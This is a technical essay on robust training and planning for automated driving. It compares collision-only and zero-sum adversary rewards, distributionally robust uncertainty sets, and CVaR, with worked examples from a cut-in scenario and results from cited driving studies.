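Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL's success rate is at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods. This is a relative increase, from 68.17% to 87.17%, or 19 percentage points. It excludes the weakest attack, where IGCARL did slightly worse than several earlier methods. CARRL's headline figure, a collision rate at least 22.66% lower, is in percentage points. It comes from the strongest attack, where the collision rate fell from 61.33% to 38.67%. Some of CARRL's safety may come from driving slowly. Without attacks, it averaged 10.98 metres per second, compared with 12.97 for a conventionally trained policy that also completed every turn.

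The comparisons are noisier than they appear from the headline results. DARRL, the strongest earlier method in Fan and colleagues' attack tests, completed 98.50% of turns in their attack-free experiments but only 81.67% in those of Wei and colleagues. IGCARL and DARRL both did better at $\epsilon=0.05$ than at 0.03, so a larger $\epsilon$ did not reliably make the test harder.

A bigger problem for the argument about rewards is that DARRL's adversary already sought collisions and was not zero-sum, according to Fan and colleagues' own comparison of methods. IGCARL's lead over DARRL must come from something else, perhaps its multi-step attacks or its extra restrictions on the policy. Neither team trained a zero-sum version of its own adversary. The only variant of CARRL that Wei and colleagues tested removed the limit on the number of attacks and did not change the reward.

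The results are also more relevant to faulty or manipulated sensors than to dangerous traffic. The other cars follow the simulator's ordinary driving rules, and the policy learns to hold steady when its inputs are slightly wrong. Holding steady could even be harmful when another car cuts in, because the earliest sign of a cut-in is a small but real change in that car's position. The argument for a collision-only reward may still apply to adversaries that drive cars, but these experiments don't test that.

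### Collisions only, or the whole reward?

The ADV-0 paper argues that the adversary should attack the whole reward, so that it also finds failures other than collisions. It adds that a policy trained against a collision-only adversary may learn to avoid a few kinds of crash while staying weak elsewhere.

How much a zero-sum adversary neglects crashes depends on how heavily the ego reward penalises them. In IGCARL and CARRL, the ego vehicle's reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of the 15-metre-per-second maximum, and a collision subtracts 1. At 12.6 metres per second it earns 0.84 per step, so a zero-sum adversary would gain more by holding it still for two steps than from the collision penalty. The complaint about wasted effort is fair under that reward, at least if a crash does not also cut off later rewards. In ADV-0, a crash subtracts 10 and ends the drive. An early crash is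 therefore already an attractive target for a zero-sum adversary, which gains both the penalty and the reward for all the progress the car would have made.

A zero-sum adversary approaches a collision-only one as the crash penalty $\lambda$ grows. Dividing its reward $\lambda c-e$ by $\lambda$ doesn't change which behavior is optimal, and gives $c-e/\lambda$, whose second term shrinks as $\lambda$ increases. A designer who thinks a zero-sum adversary gives too little weight to crashes could therefore raise the penalty and keep the game zero-sum, although this would also make the driving policy more cautious.

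Both sides mention comfort in their arguments, but it hardly appears in their experiments. The ego rewards in IGCARL and CARRL have no comfort term, and neither does the reward for ADV-0's reinforcement-learning policies.

An experiment could separate the two views by training sets of policies that differ only in what the adversary is rewarded for: the negated ego reward, collisions alone, or collisions plus its own progress. The adversary would control vehicles, and the ego reward would include comfort. The tests would use traffic that none of the adversaries had generated and would count crashes, road departures, stalls and delays separately. If Fan and Wei are right, collision-only training should produce the fewest crashes. If the ADV-0 argument is right, training against the negated ego reward should reduce the other failures without adding crashes.

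The IGCARL and CARRL papers don't include such an experiment, but the ADV-0 paper has two partial versions in its appendix. One compares ways of choosing an attack from the same 32 candidate paths for a nearby car. Choosing by collisions alone led to crashes in 57% of cases and other failures in 8%. Choosing by the ego vehicle's estimated total return led to crashes in 51% and other failures in 21%. So each side is right about which failures its adversary finds more often.

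The other comparison, which is of training, matters more here. When the adversary learned to prefer paths based on collisions alone, the resulting policies crashed in 27.0% of test drives. When its preferences were based on the estimated total return, so that it attacked the whole reward, the policies crashed in 24.0% and their average return rose from 42.8 to 46.1. Both improvements count against the collision-only view.

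That evidence is only suggestive. The appendix gives no spread for these figures, and the 24.0% crash rate varied by about 2.4 points between training runs in the main results. The collision-only adversary may also have learned less simply because its training signal contained less information. A collision label ranks a crash above a near miss, but it cannot rank two near misses. A fairer comparison would use an adversary trained on a graded measure of how close each path came to a crash.

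### What a general-sum game gives up

A zero-sum game offers something that none of the separate rewards can fully replace. For an idealised version of its game, the ADV-0 paper proves that the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ and adversary $\psi^*$ satisfy

$$J_\tau(\pi,\psi^*)\;\le\;J_\tau(\pi^*,\psi^*)\;\le\;J_\tau(\pi^*,\psi)$$

for every policy $\pi$ and permitted adversary $\psi$. Here $J_\tau$ is the ego vehicle's expected return plus $\tau$ times the adversary's KL divergence from the traffic model, a penalty that discourages the adversary from straying far. The middle term is the value of the game. The right-hand inequality is the worst-case guarantee: against an adversary with divergence $D$, the policy's return is at least the game's value minus $\tau D$.

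The proof works by repeatedly updating an estimate of each traffic state's value. Each update multiplies the gap between any two estimates by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so every starting estimate converges to the same result. One estimate is enough for both players because the adversary's expected loss equals the policy's expected gain. With separate rewards, each player needs its own estimate, and the proof no longer holds. Wei and colleagues credit an earlier zero-sum driving system with "robust performance guarantees".

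A general-sum game may have no single value. In the pedestrian game of Lanzetti and colleagues, the vehicle gets 10 at one equilibrium and 0 at the other two. Equilibrium strategies also need not be interchangeable. If the vehicle maintains speed, as in the first equilibrium, while the family crosses, as in the second, the vehicle gets −50 and the family −100. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

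The cut-in example shows how much protection can disappear even when the equilibrium is unique. Easing off leads to a loss of 1 against the self-interested neighbour, but the loss rises to 20 if the neighbour is looking at a phone and cuts in hard, and to 60 if a car stands across the lane. Hard braking leads to a loss of 10 in every case. The equilibrium loss of 1 depends on the neighbour having the payoffs the designer wrote down.

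An adversary rewarded only for collisions preserves part of the minimax guarantee. At an equilibrium, it causes as many expected collisions as any permitted adversary could, so the policy's collision rate against it is an upper limit on the rate against any of them. Delay and discomfort have no such limit. If the adversary is also rewarded for its own progress, the limit on collisions no longer holds either, because the adversary may pass up a crash to reach its destination.

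In practice the loss is smaller than in theory, because training a neural network does not solve a zero-sum game exactly either. Designers can also measure the worst case after training, whatever reward the adversary had. Ma and colleagues did so by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. This test can expose weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain, because a better-trained adversary might find a worse outcome.

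## Building an uncertainty set around a learned model of other drivers

A designer who writes a reward for the adversary has to guess what other drivers want. The designer can instead fit a behaviour model to recorded traffic and put an uncertainty set around it. Distributionally robust optimisation then looks for the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim in reinforcement learning as a policy that still performs well when the real environment differs from the one assumed in training.

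### From recordings to a robust policy

The work goes in this order:

1. Learn a behaviour model from driving data.
2. Choose what may vary. It could be the parameters of a driver model (such as the preferred gap to the car in front), the probabilities of a few decisions (brake or drive through), or whole trajectories.
3. Choose a distance between distributions.
4. Set the radius $\varepsilon$, the largest permitted distance from the model.
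5. For a given policy or plan, find the distribution within the radius that gives the lowest expected return.
6. Improve the policy or plan against that distribution, and repeat.

The modeling errors an uncertainty set can cover depend on what it allows to vary. Varying the driver model's parameters keeps the traffic plausible, but every simulated driver still follows the model's structure. Varying whole trajectories can represent almost any driver, but it requires defining a distance between trajectories.

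Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}(\varepsilon)}J(\pi_\theta,P),\qquad \mathcal{P}(\varepsilon)=\big\{P: D\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\hat P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all } s,a\big\}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the learned model, which gives probabilities for the next traffic state $s'$ after the ego vehicle takes action $a$ in state $s$. $D$ is the chosen distance. The objective here has the same form as the minimax objective in the first section, but with $\mathcal{P}(\varepsilon)$ in place of the list of permitted adversaries.

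Reinforcement learning usually works by estimating the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust Bellman equation does this with the worst permitted probabilities instead of the model's own:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}(\varepsilon)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the worst-case return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, $V(s')$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's actions in state $s'$, and $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}(\varepsilon)$ is the set of distributions within $\varepsilon$ of the model's distribution for that state and action.

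Searching through distributions at every step would be hopeless for a neural network. With KL divergence, the search reduces to finding one positive number $\beta$:

$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\hat p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\max_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\varepsilon\Big\}$$

The right-hand side needs only samples from the learned model, and Satheesh and colleagues train a second network to estimate $\beta$. The worst distribution multiplies the model's probability for each outcome by a factor proportional to $e^{-V/\beta}$, so bad outcomes gain probability and good ones lose it. (CVaR corresponds to a set that caps this factor instead of the divergence.)

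### What each distance allows

A KL set can only reweight behaviours that the learned model already gives some probability, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero, whereas a Wasserstein set can also add new behaviours.

In the cut-in example, suppose that moving probability between any two behaviours costs the same, so that $\varepsilon$ is the amount of probability the adversary may move. Against a car that maintains speed, the adversary moves $\varepsilon$ from lane keeping, with a loss of 0, to a hard cut-in, with a loss of 100. Against a car that eases off, it moves $\varepsilon$ to the stationary car, which raises the loss from 1 to 60. The worst expected losses are then:

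- $0.15+100\varepsilon$ for maintaining speed
- $1.02+59\varepsilon$ for easing off
- $10$ for braking hard.

Easing off is best when $\varepsilon$ is between about 0.02 and 0.15. In this table, neither average-case training nor unrestricted minimax training results in easing off, although many people would do so beside a car that might cut in. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) used a set of this kind, built around the estimated probabilities of a driver switching from one driving mode to another.

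Other distances change the thresholds. The radii in the rows below are on different scales, so only the pattern of choices is comparable.

| Distance | Maintain speed | Ease off | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, all behaviours one unit apart | below 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.15 | above 0.15 |
| Wasserstein, neighbouring rows one unit apart | below 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.45 | above 0.45 |
| KL divergence | below 0.018 | 0.018 to 2.6 | above 2.6 |

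When neighbouring rows are one unit apart, a stationary car is three units from lane keeping, so the same radius produces a third as many stationary cars and the ego vehicle can ease off for longer. The driving data don't determine whether this distance should be one unit or three. A near miss and a crash will be close together if the designer measures distance in metres between paths, but may be far apart if the designer measures it by what the drivers intended.

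In the KL row, the policy chooses the same middle action. It switches to braking only when the adversary can raise hard cut-ins to 47% of encounters, the share at which braking is justified. The calculation does not include the loss of 60 from easing off before a stationary car.

A designer can fix this by giving every listed behaviour a small minimum probability. The exact minimum has a fairly small effect. With a KL radius of 0.05, the adversary can raise a one-in-a-million event to about 0.6% of encounters and a one-in-100-million event to about 0.4%. The fix works only for behaviours that someone thought to list. A Wasserstein set has a similar limit, because the designer must still define the space of behaviours within which probability can move.

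### One driver, or a new one at every step

In the robust Bellman equation, every state and action has its own uncertainty set, and the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in the next. Researchers call the combined set rectangular because it contains every combination of these choices. The equation depends on this property, which also makes policies cautious because the adversary can choose the worst case at every step.

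Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbouring driver is either assertive or timid throughout a merge. An assertive driver takes the gap, which causes the ego vehicle a loss of 4 at the start and none later. A timid driver causes no loss at the start but a loss of 4 at the end by hesitating. A rectangular set also allows the neighbour to take the gap and then hesitate, so the computed worst-case loss is 8. A policy trained on that figure would accept a loss of 6 to avoid the merge, even though neither type of driver could cause a loss greater than 4.

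Small per-step radii also add up. If an encounter lasts ten steps and the adversary can divert 2% of the probability to a hazard at each step, a hazard can occur in up to 18% of encounters. In the cut-in example, a 2% radius for the whole encounter puts the car on the border between maintaining speed and easing off, while an 18% radius is enough to make it brake hard.

The alternative is to assume that the unknown driver model stays fixed for the whole drive. *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Leurent, Blanco and colleagues, 2019), an early driving study, made this assumption for a simulated car approaching a roundabout with flowing traffic. In one experiment the other cars' exits were unknown, and in the other the unknowns were the parameters that governed their following distances and lane changes. An uncertainty set built on this assumption is not rectangular,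 so the robust Bellman equation does not hold. For the unknown exits, Leurent and colleagues instead simulated whole sequences of the car's actions under every driver model and chose the sequence with the highest worst-case total reward.

The planner must take the minimum over the models at the end of each sequence. If it takes the minimum earlier, after finding the best continuation under each model separately, it in effect assumes that the car will later know which model is true, and it can choose a worse plan.

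One method handles the unknown parameters by computing a box that contains every position the other cars could reach at each moment, then adding up the worst reward in each box. This brings back some of the caution of a rectangular set, since the worst positions at successive moments may belong to different drivers.

Each planner ran for 100 simulated episodes. The nominal planner picked one driver model at random from the set and planned as if it were correct. An oracle that was given the true models had a worst return of 9.83 and a mean of 10.84.

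| What was unknown | Planner | Worst return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | Nominal | 2.09 | 8.85 |
| Exits | Robust | 8.99 | 10.78 |
| Driver parameters | Nominal | 1.99 | 9.95 |
| Driver parameters | Robust | 7.88 | 10.73 |

Robust planning improved both average and worst-case performance over the nominal planner, but the nominal planner is a weak baseline because it relies on a single driver model. Leurent and colleagues did not test a planner that averages over all the driver models, which would also have avoided that reliance. They drew the simulated drivers from the same set that the robust planner used, so the set was guaranteed to contain the true driver models.

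The ego vehicle can also learn about a driver whose habits persist. *FormulaZero*, a racing system that Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) built for one-tenth-scale cars, keeps a library of prototype opponents generated by racing simulated cars against one another. During a race, it assigns each prototype a probability, updates these probabilities from the opponent's behavior, and scores its plans against the worst-case probabilities within a fixed chi-squared distance of the current ones. An uncertainty set defined by chi-squared distance, like one defined by KL divergence, can only reweight prototypes that already have some probability.

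Sinha and colleagues ran 400 simulated races at each of six radii. When the car's beliefs about its opponent were held fixed, the share of time it spent less than half a second from a crash fell from 7.9% at the smallest radius to 5.8% at the largest, with a low of 4.8% at an intermediate radius. Its win rate also fell between the smallest and largest radii, from 59% to 50%. When the car updated its beliefs, it won 59% of races at both of those radii, so learning about the opponent made up for the wins lost by using a larger radius.

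They then raced the car against two human-designed opponents from outside the library, 180 times each. With updating on, the car won 72% and 74% of races with a large radius, compared with 68% and 59% with a small one. Only the gain against the second opponent is clearly larger than chance variation. That gain suggests that hedging among known behaviours can help against an unknown one, even when the uncertainty set cannot represent it.

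The car needed about 15 seconds to identify a simulated opponent, and about four times as many observations on the real track. A driver who cuts in on a motorway leaves much less time. For ordinary traffic, a sensible compromise may be to have the adversary make one choice from the uncertainty set for each new neighbouring driver and keep it for the whole encounter.

### Setting the radius

If the uncertainty set is meant to cover errors from limited data, its radius should depend on the amount of data. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026) worked out this relationship in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, for a planner developed at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo. In their test, an automated vehicle and a human driver approach a crossing, each 15 metres away and travelling at 20 km/h. The human brakes or drives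 through, with probabilities that depend on how soon each vehicle will arrive. The planner learns these probabilities from $n$ recorded decisions.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the average KL divergence between the true and learned probabilities is at most

$$r=\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}\Big(2+\sqrt{2\log(2/\alpha)}\Big)$$

where $B$ and $R$ cap the size of the model's inputs and parameters. A small average error over all situations can still hide a large error in one of them, so the planner uses the larger radius $\sqrt r$ in each. It then minimises its worst expected cost over a tree of possible human decisions, six steps of one second, with a separate uncertainty set at every branching point. It also limits the worst-case probability of coming too close to the other vehicle to 10%.

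Börve and colleagues compared it with a fully robust planner, which guards against every possible human decision, however unlikely, and with an ideal planner that knows the true probabilities.

| | Fully robust | $n=10^3$ | $n=10^6$ | $n=10^9$ | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 188.55 | 45.32 | 30.50 | 24.36 | 18.85 |
| Automated vehicle crosses first (%) | 1.71 | 50.00 | 50.31 | 55.90 | 58.76 |
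| Safety distance violated (%) | 0.00 | about 0 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 2.92 |

A thousand recorded decisions removed most of the performance penalty of full robustness with almost no loss of safety. Improvement was slow after that. The radius of the uncertainty set shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size $n$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Börve and colleagues suspect that their bounds are too conservative.

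The guarantee is weaker than the table suggests. The true probabilities for a given situation lie inside the set with probability at least $(1-\sqrt r)(1-\alpha)$. In this test $BR$ is 18, which makes $r$ greater than 1 at a thousand samples for any choice of $\alpha$, so there is no guarantee at that sample size. With $\alpha=0.05$, the guaranteed probability is about 67% at a million samples and 90% at a billion. The good result at a thousand samples is therefore evidence only about this simulated crossing, where the human's decisions follow exactly the type of formula the planner fits.

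Data may be scarce for one hazard and plentiful for everything else. In a small driving task in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), an agent that kept a range of crash probabilities for each cell avoided a rarely observed hazard, while an agent that kept a single estimate for each cell drove into it.

More data of the same kind cannot account for a change in how people drive, and covering such a change may require a far larger radius. Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, provide a rare measurement of how far apart driving behaviors can be. They simulated cooperative vehicles that tried to avoid the ego vehicle, neutral ones that ignored it, and adversarial ones that changed speed to provoke a collision. They compared the trajectories using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance based on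 how much the averages of smooth functions differ between two distributions. The distance was 0.00054 between two batches of cooperative trajectories, 0.62 between cooperative and neutral trajectories, and 1.67 between cooperative and adversarial ones. A radius chosen to cover the variation between cooperative batches would have to grow more than a thousandfold to cover even the neutral vehicles.

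Their planner learned only from cooperative vehicles, and they ran it 25 times against each type in each of two scenarios. It kept farther from the other vehicle as they enlarged the radius, while a planner that assumed constant speed stayed close to the minimum safe distance and often collided. Their planner also centres its set on a prediction that depends on the ego vehicle's plan, so the set changes with the plan. This partly answers the objection that people respond to a car's caution, provided the recordings contain such responses.

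A drawback of a fixed radius is that it stays the same however uncertain the model's predictions are. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) varies the set's size with evidential learning, in which a network predicts a range of plausible bell curves for an obstacle's position instead of a single one. The uncertainty set contains the bell curves in the network's 90% region, so it grows when the network's predictions are more uncertain.

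The tests used the CARLA simulator, with 100 runs per planner. In the confident case, the obstacle was a car, which the network's training data included. In the uncertain case, it was a motorcycle, which the training data did not include, and the laser scanner was at a height not used in training. Some runs in each case ended without a collision but short of the destination.

| Planner | Confident: reached destination | Confident: collided | Uncertain: reached destination | Uncertain: collided |
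|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR, no uncertainty set | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Wasserstein set, fixed radius | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| Evidential set | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

Both uncertainty sets prevented nearly all collisions with the motorcycle, but the fixed-radius set usually stopped the car from reaching its destination, even when the obstacle was familiar. Ham and Ahn attribute this partly to an approximation in the fixed-radius planner that left it with no feasible plan, so the gap overstates the benefit of a varying radius. The obstacles were also stationary, and the uncertainty was about their positions. Applying the method to drivers would require a network that can reliably estimate its own uncertainty about what a driver will do next, which the experiment did not test.

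### Planning with a set and training with one

All these driving systems are planners, which solve an optimisation problem while the car is moving. A trained policy is optimised beforehand and only computes an action on the road. This difference affects how useful the results are for choosing a training objective.

A planner can change its uncertainty set from moment to moment, as the planners of Ham and Ahn and of Rahaman and colleagues do. A policy trained with one fixed radius is equally cautious everywhere, unless the designer also gives it a measure of the model's uncertainty as an input. The planner's flexibility requires more computing time. The fixed-radius Wasserstein planner that Ham and Ahn tested took over a second per decision, although their own method took about 0.2 seconds. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a planner with a Wasserstein set in real time on a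 one-fifth-scale vehicle, but the set covered errors in the model of the vehicle's own motion, not the behaviour of other drivers.

Unlike planning, training requires the policy to learn from its own value estimates, and a large radius makes those estimates very low from the start. Satheesh and colleagues found that policies trained with large fixed radii became unstable or overcautious, while those trained with small ones could not cope with disturbances. They therefore start with a small radius and enlarge it as the policy improves. The pace depends on $\beta$, which measures how much worst-case return the policy would lose if the radius grew slightly. A large $\beta$ indicates that the policy is coping poorly with the current radius, so the schedule slows down or reverses. Across several simulated control tasks, such as controlling a hopping robot, none of which involved driving, this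 method raised returns under disturbances by an average of 24.1% over alternatives that included fixed radii and simpler schedules.

The closest evidence about training a driving policy comes from ADV-0, which outperformed policies trained on replayed traffic using a KL penalty and no fixed radius. This result supports restraining the adversary in general, but it does not show which distance or radius a designer should use. The planning studies cannot settle that for training either. They provide stronger evidence that a moderate uncertainty set leads to sensible driving than that reinforcement learning will find a policy that drives that way.

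### The limits of learned probabilities

Every method described so far starts from a learned model. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue that such models fail at the very low violation probabilities that safe driving requires. A car that is safe with probability 0.999 in every ten-second stretch would have a safety violation about every three hours. Human drivers have fewer than one violation per ten million such stretches, so Cheng and colleagues ask for one in 100 million. The published methods they surveyed guaranteed one in a thousand at best.

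They then tested whether learned models could reach that level, using highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. To make the task easy, they ensured that each test trajectory had close matches in the training data and gave the models each car's target lane. A bell-curve model was roughly accurate for events with a probability of 1% or more, but for rarer events its errors grew to several orders of magnitude. Combining as many as four bell curves did not help. Estimating the limits from the data without assuming any curve also failed for rare events, because almost no recordings lay beyond the limits.

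The amount of data needed grew in proportion to the rarity of the event. If that trend held for events as rare as one in 100 million, the method would need trillions of kilometres of recordings. For comparison, all the vehicles in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. A theoretical lower bound on sample size grows in the same proportion, so Cheng and colleagues doubt that a better method of the same type would need much less data.

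An uncertainty set is a partial answer, since it does not take the model's probabilities at face value, but it makes the planner much more cautious. With a KL radius of 0.05, roughly what Börve and colleagues obtained from a billion samples, an event that the model puts at one in 100 million can have a probability as high as about one in 240 encounters. The planner may then avoid a crash that the model had wrongly dismissed, and its guarantee is true where the model's was false. But that guarantee is far too weak, because the planner cannot promise one in 100 million without treating almost every nearby driver as a threat.

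Conformal prediction, another partial answer, works with any model and draws a region around each forecast large enough to have contained most past outcomes. According to the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), it assumes only that the order of the data doesn't matter, and it needs roughly $1/\delta$ samples for a failure rate of $\delta$. A failure rate of one in 100 million would therefore take about 100 million samples. If each lasts ten seconds, that is about 280,000 hours of driving, which a large fleet could collect. However, the guarantee is an average over all situations, so a car could meet it while failing often at one kind of junction. The guarantee also lapses if people start to drive differently around automated cars.

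Cheng and colleagues propose handling the worst behaviour with rules that people follow instead of probabilities. For example, a driver who appears to yield to a merging car will not then speed up to hit it. The planner would use learned predictions for ordinary driving and treat the rule as certain, so the car would not have to prepare for the malicious behaviour that a zero-sum adversary would use. But someone looking at a phone can break the same rule by accident. The car is then safe only as often as people follow the rule, and someone still has to estimate how often these rare violations occur.

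## Tail-risk objectives and the limited adversary hidden in them

Uncertainty sets address doubt about the behaviour model's probabilities. Tail-risk objectives address a different problem. Even when the probabilities are right, thousands of smooth drives can outweigh one crash in an average. A tail-risk objective therefore trains the policy only on its worst outcomes. This is mathematically equivalent to training against an adversary, although the definition doesn't include one explicitly. The designer sets the adversary's strength by choosing how much of the tail to count.

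### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z:\;P(Z\le z)\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

In the cut-in example at $\alpha=0.05$, the value at risk is 0 for maintaining speed, 1 for easing off and 10 for braking hard. A policy trained to minimise it would maintain speed, because the neighbour keeps its lane in 98.9% of encounters. The policy would do the same if the loss from a hard cut-in were a million instead of 100, since value at risk measures where the tail starts, regardless of how large the losses in it are.

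Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to calculate value at risk and minimise CVaR at the same time, using the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-w)^+\big]\Big\}$$

where $(Z-w)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold $w$, or zero if it does not. The value at risk is a threshold that attains the minimum. For maintaining speed at $\alpha=0.05$ the best threshold is 0, and CVaR is 0.15/0.05 = 3.0. For easing off it is 1, and CVaR is 1 + (0.001 × 19)/0.05 = 1.38.

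When there are only a few possible outcomes, the worst 5% usually includes only part of one of them. Here it includes all the hard cut-ins (0.1%), all the mild ones (1%) and enough lane keeping (3.9%) to reach 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the theory to such cases.

| $\alpha$ | Maintain speed | Ease off | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
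| 1 (plain average) | 0.15 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.38 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Easing off has the lowest CVaR for any $\alpha$ between about 0.002 and 0.13, so a designer who wants this moderate behaviour does not need to choose $\alpha$ precisely.

### The adversary in the formula

Suppose an adversary may replace the model's probabilities $p$ with others, $q$, but may not multiply the probability of any outcome by more than $1/\alpha$. To do the most damage, it raises the worst outcome to its cap, then the next worst, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens exactly when it has used up the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original distribution. Every outcome in that fraction now has $1/\alpha$ times its old weight and everything else has none, so the expected loss under $q$ is the average over the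 worst $\alpha$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{q\,\le\,p/\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

This is the dual form of CVaR. The minimisation formula follows from it when $w$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the adversary's probabilities total 1. For a given $w$, the adversary assigns probability up to the cap wherever the loss exceeds $w$, and minimising over $w$ finds the value at which the assigned probabilities total 1.

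At $\alpha=0.05$ the adversary can multiply any encounter type's probability by at most 20. It raises hard cut-ins from 0.1% to 2% of encounters and mild ones from 1% to 20%, which leaves 78% for lane keeping. Maintaining speed then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.0, as before. At $\alpha\approx0.0021$ the adversary can raise hard cut-ins to 47%, the share above which braking has the lowest average loss.

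Training on CVaR is therefore minimax training in which the adversary's only restriction is this cap. This guarantees that the true expected loss is at most the CVaR computed from the model, as long as no outcome is really more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the model predicts.

The adversary can also be limited by KL divergence. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) defines the entropic value at risk, a relative of CVaR whose adversary may use any distribution with a KL divergence of at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. Every distribution that respects the cap of $1/\alpha$ also respects this limit, so the entropic version is at least as cautious as CVaR at the same $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it already leads to hard braking in the cut-in example.

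The difference is larger for very rare events, because inflating a tiny probability adds little to the KL divergence. A KL limit of 0.05 lets the adversary raise a one-in-a-million event to 0.6% of encounters. CVaR would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.00017 to allow the same increase.

### One budget for the whole drive

A drive is a sequence of traffic states, and the model can be wrong at each of them. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, worked out what the cap means in that setting. Let $\delta_t$ be the factor by which the adversary changes the probability of the transition that occurs at step $t$. The probability of a complete drive is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary changes it by the product of the factors. Applying the dual form to complete drives gives the constraint

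$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

on every possible drive, and the worst expected loss under this constraint is exactly the CVaR of the drive's total loss. The adversary has one budget of $1/\alpha$ and spends it multiplicatively. In the words of Chow and colleagues, "the worst cannot happen at each time". The adversary also has to remember what has happened so far: in the textbook treatment *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the matching uncertainty set consists of transition probabilities that depend on the history.

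*ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) turns this result into a training game. The adversary sees the probabilities of the next states and its remaining budget, then chooses a factor by which to multiply each probability. Its budget is then divided by the factor for whichever state occurs. Suppose it starts with a budget of 20 and raises the chance that a merging driver hesitates from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4, a factor of 4. If the driver hesitates, the budget falls to 5. The chance that the driver does not hesitate has been multiplied by 0.8, so in that case the budget rises to 25.

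The policy and the adversary can both use ordinary reinforcement learning, since one maximises an expected return and the other minimises it. Godbout and colleagues prove that if the policy's expected return against its worst adversary is within $\varepsilon$ of the game's equilibrium value, its CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Training this way requires a simulator whose transition probabilities the adversary can read and alter. A behaviour model that outputs probabilities meets this requirement, but traffic that follows fixed rules does not.

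### How small α must be

Because of this equivalence, the choice of $\alpha$ depends on how much the model might underestimate the probability of a bad drive. If the model gives an event a probability of one in a million but it happens once in 10,000 encounters, the model is off by a factor of 100 and $\alpha$ must be 0.01 or less. Small errors multiply when they recur. A model that halves the true probability of a dangerous move at each of ten steps underestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so $\alpha$ must be about 0.001. With twenty such steps, it must be about $10^{-6}$.

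The guarantee can allow for an error even if the policy does nothing about it. Suppose the designer gives the stationary car a probability of one in a million. At $\alpha=0.01$ the adversary can raise that to one in 10,000, which adds only about 0.006 to the CVaR of easing off. Braking has a cost of 10 in every encounter, so the policy keeps easing off, which is right if stationary cars really are that rare.

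Like a KL limit, CVaR ignores any event to which the model gives zero probability, whatever the value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$ the policy eases off, which loses 60 when a car stands across the lane, but its objective does not include that loss. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst loss among outcomes that have nonzero probability under the model. When $\alpha$ is below about 0.002, the policy does brake and is safe from the stationary car, but only because braking is also the right response to hard cut-ins. If the driving data had contained no hard cut-ins either, easing off would never lose more than 1 under the model, and the policy would not brake at any $\alpha$.

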